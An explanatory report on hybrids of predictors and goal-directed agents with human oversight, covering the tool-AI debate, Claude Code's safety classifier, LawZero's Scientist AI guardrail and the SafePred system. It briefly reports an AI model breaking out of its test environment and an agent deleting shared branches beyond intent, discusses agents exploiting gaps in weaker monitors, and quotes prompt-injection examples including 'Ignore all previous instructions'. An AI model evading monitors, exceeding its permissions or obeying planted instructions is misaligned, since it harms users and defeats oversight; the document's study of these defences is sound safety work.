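# Combining predictive models with goal-directed agents under human supervision: designs and evidence

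## Predictors, agents and the ways to combine them

A predictive model estimates what will happen, while a goal-directed agent chooses actions to bring something about. Many automated systems combine the two and keep a person in charge. For example, an automated insulin pump forecasts a patient's blood sugar and adjusts the dose, and some software agents pass each command they propose to a second model, which estimates whether it would do damage. Designers of these hybrids hope to get most of an agent's usefulness with less of the danger. Whether they succeed depends on how they connect the parts, and can also depend on what the hybrid is compared with.

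### The parts, in one car journey

A predictor outputs probabilities or forecasts and does not itself choose actions. An example is a traffic model that gives a 70% chance of a jam on the ring road at five o'clock. An agent selects actions to reach a goal, as a self-driving car does when it takes a passenger to the airport. The planner is the part of the car's software that compares possible actions, such as taking the ring road, the tunnel or side streets, and picks one. To compare them, it needs a world model, a predictor that takes a situation and a possible action and forecasts the resulting situation. For example, the world model might forecast where the car will be in ten minutes if it enters the tunnel now. The passenger is the supervisor, who names the airport, mentions the terminal, agrees to a toll or takes the wheel.

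The car also works in a closed loop, where its actions change the world and the results become its next inputs. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) holds that this loop is what makes an agent more than a predictor.

In working systems, predictors and agents are harder to tell apart. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a policy, the rule by which an agent selects actions, is itself a kind of prediction, of the next action given the task and everything so far. The text used to train a language model contains many records of what people did and what followed. With the same training, a model can therefore forecast consequences or act much like a policy, depending on what the user asks it to continue.

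Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent has to contain a predictor. Their agent receives goals made of up to *n* sub-goals, and its success rate is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible agent's. They offer it either-or goals and record which branch it pursues. A competent agent pursues the likelier branch, so its choices reveal the probabilities with which its environment moves from one state to another. For a transition with true probability *P*, the estimate is off by at most

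√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An agent that does 90% as well as the best possible one on goals of up to 101 sub-goals thus reveals the probability of a fifty-fifty transition to within about 7.5 percentage points. The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules that the agent observes fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly observed environments and to less general agents. The theorem does not show the converse, that a capable predictor must contain an agent, and proposals for a predictor without goals depend on the converse being false.

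### The dispute over "tool AI"

If agents are the dangerous part, the simplest option is to build systems without them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for something close to this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a review of a charity that worked on catastrophic risks from superhuman AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow, adjust or ignore.

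Karnofsky described an agent as a program that calculates which action would maximize some parameter, given a data set, and then executes that action. A "tool" does the same calculation but, instead of acting, summarizes for a person the recommended action, its likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives that also scored well. Programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of very advanced AI. He saw no reason to expect trickery from a program that only displays its scores, because it has no instruction to maximize anything in the world. He answered the objection that people racing for power would build agents anyway by arguing that they would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security against them.

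Karnofsky's tool is more than a predictor, since it still contains a planner that ranks actions. Only execution passes to the person.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools economically and be more intelligent. The economic argument is that human oversight limits how fast a tool can work. If human review takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double the system's speed. The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better when it can choose its own data, experiments and amount of computation. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human players' moves, then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Branwen also offered a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best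 tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting. He doubted that human review would be a reliable check, because a summary may leave out the drawback that matters and people check a tool less the more they trust it.

The short proof holds for the best attainable performance, provided the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, a condition Branwen states. It has no bearing on safety, because an agent that could confine itself to answering questions may also do something else. The bottleneck argument is stronger, but how strong it is depends on the task.

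K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues for many AI services with bounded tasks instead of one general agent. A translation service, for example, may draw on vast knowledge of the world, but training for quality and efficiency focuses that knowledge on translation. Drexler concedes direct AI control where decisions must be fast, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He argues that strategic decisions usually leave people time to think, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options.

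Two objections remain. Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* observes that a system asked for the best plan within its owner's resources has to count itself among those resources, so it may recommend that the owner let it act. Drexler has a partial answer to worries about advice. Optimizing an adviser for final results also rewards it for manipulating the client's decision, but developers can remove that incentive by optimizing for the results of each option on condition that someone takes it. Letting the system act may still be the best-scoring option, however, and then the person has to be willing to turn it down.

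The other objection is that Karnofsky's steps may not be separable in a learned model. Developers do not write the model's steps one by one, so there may be no execution instruction to delete. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour whether or not developers want it. It cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

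Events have supported Branwen's economic argument. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company's programming agent would by default no longer ask individual and small-team subscribers to approve each action. Developers chose the agent and added a predictor to restrain it, a classifier that examines commands in the user's place and blocks the risky ones.

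### Where the forecast enters

A designer who combines a predictor with an agent must decide how the forecast will affect action. In an advisory design, the agent or the person sees the forecast and may ignore it. For example, a car displays "jam likely on the ring road" and the passenger decides what to do. A wrong forecast does harm only if somebody acts on it, and the passenger can use information missing from the model, such as a road closure announced that morning. However, this design takes more time and depends on the recipient's judgment about when to follow the forecast. Advice can also change the conditions it describes, as when thousands of drivers follow the same route forecast and shift the traffic. Branwen uses this point to argue against treating Google Maps as a mere tool.

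The forecast can instead serve as a simulator inside the planner. In model predictive control, the standard engineering version, the planner forecasts the effects of several possible action sequences, takes the first step of the best one, and then repeats the process from the new situation. The car can reject the tunnel without driving into it. However, the accuracy of the world model limits the agent's performance, as Richens and colleagues note. Searching for the action with the best forecast makes this worse, because it tends to select actions whose results the model overestimates. Errors also build up with the horizon, the distance ahead that a forecast reaches. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently, a ten-step forecast is right about 60% of the time. Forecasting again after every step limits these errors but takes computation, and Nowaczyk lists missed planning deadlines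 and stale plans among the typical failures of such systems.

In a veto design, a component called a guardrail blocks any proposed action whose forecast harm exceeds a threshold, so the car will not enter a flooded underpass however much time it would save. The guardrail only has to recognize bad actions, not find good ones, and a developer can add it to an agent that somebody else built. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal would use a predictor without goals as the guardrail. A guardrail can block safe actions and miss harmful ones, and raising the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. A veto also does not make the agent more competent. If the agent has no acceptable alternative, it simply stops, which is why the generic agent loop in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) sends a plan that violates policy back for repair.

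Designers can use several of these at once. Nowaczyk's running example is an agent that manages the batteries of a vehicle fleet. When an overheating alert arrives, the planner drafts an explanation and proposes a simulation. If the simulated risk exceeds a limit, the system opens a priority ticket and reduces the vehicle's power, which it can undo. If any check fails, it takes no action and calls a human. The example illustrates an architecture and includes no performance figures. Nowaczyk expects hybrids to fail mostly where layers meet, because it is unclear which layer has authority or when one should hand over to another.

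### Where the person stands

Engineers have graded how people and machines divide control since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales from that one to the levels of driving automation. For AI agents, it adopts the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

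In hybrids, the supervisor may set the goal, supply information, approve actions or take over when something goes wrong. One person often does several of these.

Setting the goal takes the least attention from a person but leaves the most room for the agent to misunderstand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case where a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a project's code) and it deleted branches on the shared server, which the user may never have meant. A person can prevent such misunderstandings by supplying information, but the agent has to recognize that it should ask, and each question interrupts someone.

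People can start approving an agent's actions out of habit, which weakens approval as a form of control even though nothing happens without their consent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of this. In an experiment, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, the drop within sessions is consistent with repetition reducing attention.

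A human fallback sees only the cases that the system cannot handle. This saves the person's attention, but they arrive without having followed events and may be out of practice. Branwen notes that in high-frequency trading, losses can mount before anyone works out what has gone wrong. The trigger for the hand-over also matters. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

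### A veto in numbers

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are safe. A guardrail blocks 80% of the harmful actions and 5% of the safe ones. It therefore blocks 16 harmful actions and 49 safe ones, and lets 4 harmful actions through. Only about a quarter of the 65 blocked actions are harmful. A reviewer then examines these 65 and releases 45 of the safe actions, but also 2 of the harmful ones.

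| Arrangement | Safe actions carried out | Harmful actions carried out | Actions a person examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| Agent with veto | 931 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent with veto and reviewer | 976 | 6 | 65 |

The reviewer restores nearly all of the lost usefulness but raises the number of harmful actions by half. A reviewer who sees only blocked actions cannot lower that number, because the 4 missed actions are never reviewed. Review allows 45 more safe actions and 2 more harmful ones, so it is worthwhile if one harmful action does less damage than 22.5 safe ones do good. That is plausible for edits to a file that anyone can restore, but not for deleting a company's customer database.

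The share of false alarms also depends on how common harmful actions are. If only 2 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, the same guardrail would still block about 50 safe ones, and roughly 97% of the actions that reached the reviewer would be false alarms. The reviewer could then easily get into the habit of clicking "release" without checking.

Real guardrails involve the same trade-off. Anthropic built its classifier in two stages. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower stage reconsidered everything the filter had flagged, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. In the invented example of 1,000 actions, the filter alone would block about 83 safe actions and let 1 harmful one through, while the two stages together would block about 4 and let through 3 or 4. The miss rates are rough because they come from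 only 52 real cases. Anthropic accepts some wrongful blocks because a block does not end the task. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, which takes one retry.

### What a fair test has to compare

To show that a hybrid is worth building, an evaluator needs to test at least three arrangements on the same tasks: a person with the predictor's forecasts but no agent, the agent without the predictor or the supervisor, and the hybrid. Each needs separate scores for work done and harm caused. Comparing the hybrid with the agent alone shows how much the restraints reduce both harm and work done. Comparing it with the person and predictor shows whether the agent is necessary, because if people with good forecasts do the job equally well, there is no reason to accept an agent's risks.

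Many evaluations compare the hybrid only with an unaided human. If the hybrid wins, that establishes augmentation (the combination does better than the human alone) but not synergy (it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone). "Advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs, shows how much the two can differ. In Branwen's account, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders; later, people added a good deal by choosing among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click. Even then, a human with a program would have easily beaten a human without one, so the comparison would still have favoured the team after the human had become its weak point.

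Safety claims need the same care. Anthropic's experiment compared testers with the classifier, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands against the testers' 143, but it did not test the two together. The published overlap allows an estimate. The classifier stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. If either could block a command, the pair would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone. If instead the testers could release whatever the classifier had blocked, and judged as they did in the study, only 137 commands would have stayed blocked. People would presumably look harder at a command the classifier had already blocked. Rejection rates do vary with the type of request, as Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, against 3% of single permission requests. But measuring how much harder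 people would look requires testing them together with the classifier.

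## Scientist AI, a predictor without goals that vetoes an agent's actions

If a company uses one language model as a guardrail to check another's commands, and training has given both models similar unwanted goals, the checker may approve actions it should block. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, a checker designed to have no goals.

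*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unwanted goals to two features of current training. Language models first learn to imitate human text, which reflects human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the answers that human evaluators prefer, which favours outputs that sway the evaluator. The paper uses the term "implicit agency" for the resulting goal-directed behaviour, which no designer specified. Its proposed design keeps both features out of the predictor and leaves all actions to separate code that people can inspect.

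### From source text to probabilities

An automated process called contextualization first converts the source text for training into statements that are either true or false, and keeps "someone claimed X" apart from "X is true". For example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The training data records only that the society made this claim. The claim itself remains an open hypothesis, and the predictor assigns it a probability. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results enter the data as facts. Everything else, even "Hello!", becomes a record of who said what, where and when.

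LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that a predictor trained on such records has no incentive to imitate the deceptive or self-preserving passages in human writing, because it only has to explain why somebody wrote them. The same treatment should weaken attacks that hide commands in text, because "Ignore all previous instructions" enters the system as the fact that someone wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. It will not always be obvious whether to label a statement a fact or a claim. Their example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, yet they label published scientific theories as claims. A false statement labeled as a fact would do more damage than one labeled as a claim, because the predictor does not weigh facts against other evidence.

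The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence. Calculating it means multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a drug has a 50% prior chance of working, and three independent laboratories report that it works. Each would report this with 80% probability if the drug works and 30% if it does not. The products are 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 and 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.0135, so the posterior probability that the drug works is 0.256 / 0.2695, or 95%. The records include the source of each claim because the source can change this result. If all three reports came from a manufacturer that would praise the drug whether or not it worked, the posterior would stay at 50%.

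Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for every statement about the world, so a neural network estimates it. A user enters a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and the network returns a probability. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Bengio, describes the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" In the Scientist AI proposal, a predictor is honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the model, and never on the effects of answering, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

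Most causes never appear in the data as facts, so a second learned component, the explainer, proposes hidden causes in ordinary language. The predictor then estimates how probable each one is. When the data contain a claim, one of the causes the explainer proposes must be that the claim is true. For the laboratory reports, it would have to propose "the drug works" and might add "the laboratories share a sponsor". The predictor trains on these proposals so that it learns to handle statements nobody has verified. After training, it can average its answer over several sets of causes and show these sets to the user as an explanation.

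### The rule for withholding an answer

The predictor only outputs probabilities. Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, sends it queries, calls other tools and controls what is released. The scaffold can also pass an untrusted agent's proposed actions to the predictor for assessment, which makes the whole system a veto design.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold obtains two estimates for a harmful event *H* that the designers have defined: its probability if the answer goes out, and its probability if the system abstains. It withholds the answer if

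log-odds(*H* if released) − log-odds(*H* if withheld) ≥ α,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and α is a threshold that the designers choose. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the procedure's chance of success at 55%, and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30%. The scaffold returns no prediction. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds by about 3.7.

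The guardrail compares each answer with abstaining, so it does not block answers over dangers that they do not affect. But because the rule uses log-odds, it is stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. With α at 0.5, it would block an answer that raises the chance of a disaster from 0.01% to 0.1%, a change of 2.3 in log-odds. It would release one that raises the chance from 50% to 60%, a change of 0.4, although this adds about a hundred times as much risk.

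The rule also assumes that abstaining is safe. Declining to answer a question usually is, but doing nothing can be dangerous for a car in fast traffic. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues call for a cautious default action and a separate analysis of the threshold. They also recognize that small risks from individual answers can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, its probability would rise from 0.01% to about 69%, even though no single answer came near the threshold. They therefore set a separate limit, *A*_safe, on the added risk of the whole deployment, but leave open how to divide that limit among individual answers.

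### Bounding harm with pessimistic theories

A single probability of harm can hide disagreement between theories. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' estimates can miss a danger that only this member foresees, but the highest estimate is never lower than the correct one. Taking the highest estimate across every conceivable theory would block nearly every action, so Bengio and colleagues limit the search to theories that are still plausible given the data.

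Suppose that an agent proposes an action and three theories fit the evidence to different degrees:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 3.3%, so the action would be allowed under a 5% threshold. The paper's simplest rule instead uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product of weight and harm. Here that is theory C, which gives a 60% chance of harm, so the guardrail blocks the action.

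If the weights are right, there is a 95% chance that the rule has blocked an action with a risk of 1% or less. Blocking such an action may be reasonable when the possible harm is a death, but not when it is the loss of an afternoon's work.

Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the estimate from the theory chosen by the rule is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that one theory on the list is exactly right and had a prior probability above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It does not establish how much data is enough. The independence assumption fails when an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

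The paper therefore proves another bound that allows for dependent data. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a chosen fraction of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it kept. Theory C has 0.05 of the total weight, so if the chosen fraction is 0.05 or less, the guardrail keeps theory C and blocks the action. With a fraction of 0.1, the guardrail drops theory C, the highest remaining estimate is 1%, and the action goes ahead.

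This bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if the fraction is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is 1% and the designers want 95% confidence, the fraction must be below 0.0005. With a fraction that small, the guardrail keeps many far-fetched theories, any one of which can block an action.

Both rules were tested in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options without knowing which of 1,024 possible reward rules was in force. The game exploded and ended if a reward exceeded a set limit, so pursuing reward conflicted with staying safe. Across 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds, the second rule with a very small fraction rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With medium fractions, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse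 on both explosions and reward. With large fractions, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Even a guardrail with access to the true probabilities let many games explode when its threshold was 10%, because taking a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The game gives no clear reason to prefer pessimism to averaging, even though a computer can calculate the posterior exactly in such a small world. The 2026 design uses the averaged probability, with α set low to allow for errors. That design could still block the action in the example. If the chance of harm without the action were 0.1%, the action would raise it to 3.3%, increasing the log-odds by 3.5.

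The 2024 work belongs to a wider programme called "guaranteed safe AI", proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues the same year. Their design has a world model, a safety specification that defines unacceptable states, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. Bengio and colleagues would learn the world model from data and use their bounds in the verifier. It was then an open question whether anyone could carry out the programme, and the specification remains a weak point of Scientist AI too. For example, as long as the instruments work, data cannot distinguish a theory about actual harm from one about recorded harm, and an agent might learn to tamper with the records. The 2026 paper lets designers describe harm in ordinary language and assigns probabilities to the possible readings. The paper concedes that a definition that could withstand optimization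 would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

The exact posterior has no goals, but training yields only an approximation, and its errors might form a pattern. A predictor could be accurate on most questions and still underestimate harm on just those that matter to some harmful plan. The 2026 theorem limits the probability that training produces such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind its own guardrail, raises the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe compared with never answering. At every step of training,

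probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Suppose all possible predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their loss, a measure of how far their answers deviate from the posterior. A neural network starts training with random settings, which make some predictors in a band more likely than others. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, weighted by these starting probabilities. *C*_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share within a band. If *R*_shell is one in a billion and *C*_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If *C*_bad is also a billion, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

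The proof is short. Within each band, training leaves a dangerous share of at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the average over all bands is also at most that. It is harder to show that *C*_bad and *R*_shell are small.

The case for a small *C*_bad depends on consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the training signal depends on what happens after people use the predictor's answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to predict the result. He can predict a defeat and then make it come true by playing badly. A predictor could learn to do the equivalent if developers rewarded it for forecasts that came true after release. The requirement rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and the common practice of choosing among saved versions of a model by how well they performed in use. It still allows developers to add later outcomes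 to the data for a new training run, and it allows the predictor to forecast the consequences of its own answers.

The paper expresses this mathematically as a symmetry. Swapping two futures that are equally probable under the prior must make no difference to training. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. If a predictor with this symmetry pushes the number up at −5, it must push it down equally hard at +5. It therefore cannot steer the number towards +10 from every starting point, because that would require pushing up at both −5 and +5. It can still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some hidden targets. The strength of the protection in a realistic world depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper does not analyse.

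Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm would require it to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But errors in a neural network often share a cause. A single mistaken generalization, such as "users who joke about self-harm are not at risk", could produce thousands of these misjudgments. They acknowledge that their estimate of how rare harmful predictors are can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

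Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The paper proves that the bound follows from its conditions and that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. It argues but does not prove that dangerous predictors are rare in every band, that training does not concentrate on them by accident, and that "X is true" will acquire its intended meaning in fields with few verified facts. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to cause harm, and that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk below *A*_safe.

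A simpler result holds without the claim about *C*_bad. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's. But this result covers only the limit of training, and developers will always stop at some finite point.

Experiments could refute the argument more easily than confirm it. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would show that *R*_shell is not small, but finding none would be only weak evidence that it is small. Random settings almost never produce an accurate predictor, so the low-loss bands where a useful one would end up are particularly hard to sample.

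### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only the risk that the predictor itself acts as if it had a hidden goal. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, groups of interacting predictors, or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

The first exclusion matters a lot for a guardrail. Claude Code's classifier misses some dangerous actions, and those misses can be explained without a hidden goal. A Scientist AI guardrail could miss just as many and still satisfy the theorem, as long as its misses together did not push the total risk past *A*_safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, states these limits but also describes Scientist AI as the "ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems. The theorem does not support that description, because it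 does not compare Scientist AI with any other monitor.

### Objections to the design

Forecasts can change what they predict. The design therefore treats each released forecast as an event with its own effects, and the scaffold searches for a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. There may be several. For example, if a published 5% risk of a bank failure keeps depositors calm and a published 90% risk starts a run on the bank, either forecast may be correct. The scaffold then chooses by written criteria, such as the lower probability of harm. In other cases, no forecast remains correct. Suppose drivers avoid the ring road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, which cuts the true chance to 20%, and otherwise crowd onto it, which raises the true chance to 80%. Every forecast is then wrong, and the scaffold can only release the one with the smallest error, which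 here is 50%.

This reply shows that predictions can remain well defined even when they influence events. It also means the scaffold sometimes selects which future will happen. The design allows this only if the selection happens in code that people can audit.

A harder problem is that the network may internally represent a danger that it does not report, while its output indicates safety. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor uses the same language for observed facts and hidden causes, so a user can query a hidden cause directly. Training also penalizes explanations whose stated probabilities are inconsistent with each other. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie when it expresses high confidence.

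The paper is more cautious. It concedes that the network could contain information that it cannot express in words, and that part of the network might steer safety-related answers while giving coherent explanations. It replies that such steering would require the coordinated errors that the theorem makes improbable. This reply depends on *R*_shell and *C*_bad being small, which nobody has proved.

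A guardrail less capable than the agent may be enough when checking an action is easier than devising it. For example, a person who could not write a program may still recognize that it deletes a database. But an agent that understands more than its guardrail can find actions whose harm the guardrail does not foresee. The 2024 paper lists this among its open problems, since an agent might learn to exploit gaps in the risk estimate. Bengio called it really important that the guardrail be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, in remarks to *The Guardian* quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

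Scientist AI would be expensive to build. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. According to the 2026 paper, the finished predictor should not start from an existing language model, although experiments that do could provide evidence about the method. LawZero would therefore have to build most of the predictor's knowledge from scratch while the agents that the predictor is meant to monitor continue to improve. The paper argues that the predictor's training target loses none of the predictive power of ordinary language models given the same data and computation, but does not test this.

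Connecting a predictor to code that acts may create an agent. For example, a short program could list possible actions, obtain the predicted result of each and carry out the one most likely to make money. The combined system would have a goal and a planner, with the predictor as its world model. The paper concedes that a complete system may be agentic even if its predictor is not. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* treats agency as a matter of degree with three components: the means to act, goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

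The separation lets people read the goal in the code and change it, whereas an ordinary trained agent's goals lie somewhere in its network. This is an advantage if the predictor is honest. But a readable goal can still be a bad one, and the planner would still favour actions that the predictor overrates. Scientist AI thus keeps Karnofsky's separation of calculation from execution, and relies on the guardrail and the people who write the scaffold for safety after execution.

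### What LawZero has built and measured

By late 2026 LawZero had published a design, a theorem and arguments for them, but no test of a working Scientist AI. The main experiment on LawZero's research page used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal values). The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off parts of it or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. Developers switch off parts of a model's activity during training and sometimes add noise when the model is in use, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This supports the project's concern that a model could behave differently during training, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI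 would solve the problem.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Research on agents built from the predictor is also under way.

In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced joint funding for LawZero of up to C$300 million, which could fund larger experiments. LawZero (2026) intends to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, but the announcement describes a maximum commitment, not money already received.

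Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether a trained predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations of the same statement, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X" on unfamiliar subjects. These checks could be a fairly modest first test. To show that the design is worth using, LawZero would also have to run its guardrail and an ordinary language-model classifier on the same agent's actions, with the same amount of computing, and count the harmful actions each misses and the safe ones each blocks.

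## Guardrails that forecast harm before a software agent acts

While LawZero works on a predictor without goals, several research groups have built guardrails that use existing language models to forecast the consequences of an agent's next action. These guardrails mainly target delayed harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a Python project running and changes the computer's own version of Python to do it. The project then runs, but the package manager and other services that need the old version stop working, and the owner may have to reinstall the operating system. A guardrail that examines only the command and the current screen would probably allow the change, because it solves the immediate problem.

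Chen and colleagues call that kind of guardrail reactive and their own system, SafePred, predictive.

### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred supervises agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. During set-up, a language model reads safety documents, extracts the rules and merges duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task, which is meant to catch steps that look harmless but lead away from the goal.

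When the agent proposes an action, a second language model acts as the world model. It receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps. It first predicts how the screen will change, then how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example whether it will block a later step or do something irreversible. It does not simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable when an attacker can insert text at any stage.

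The world model then lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and this list yields a risk score. SafePred blocks the action if the score is above 0.7. The score grades how serious the violations are, so it is not a probability like the ones in Scientist AI. In the four cases the paper describes in detail, every blocked action scored 0.8 and every approved one scored 0.

When SafePred vetoes an action, it identifies the rule the action would break and suggests a safer step. The agent also rewrites its plan for the rest of the task. Each new action goes through the same check until one passes or the agent runs out of attempts.

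In one case, the agent had to test a script that needed administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt for the user's password. SafePred blocked the action, and the agent waited for the user to type the real password. In another case, a document that the agent was formatting contained an instruction to email the user's login details to an outside address. When the agent began to write an email, SafePred blocked the action, and the agent returned to formatting the document.

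The other two cases mostly involve competence. One agent kept reopening the same bookmark window, and another was about to break a program while trying to fix a security flaw in it. SafePred blocked both under the general rule about serving the task. A guardrail that also catches ordinary mistakes can help an agent complete more tasks, as well as make it safer.

### What SafePred achieved

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. They tested the pair on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, a set of web tasks in which attackers have planted instructions for the agent. HarmonyGuard, the reactive guardrail in the comparison, also used Qwen3-Max and written rules.

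| Arrangement | OS-Harm: kept the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: kept the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Agent shown the rules | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure. It used about 1.9 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) as the agent alone on OS-Harm, and took about three times as long. HarmonyGuard was just as slow.

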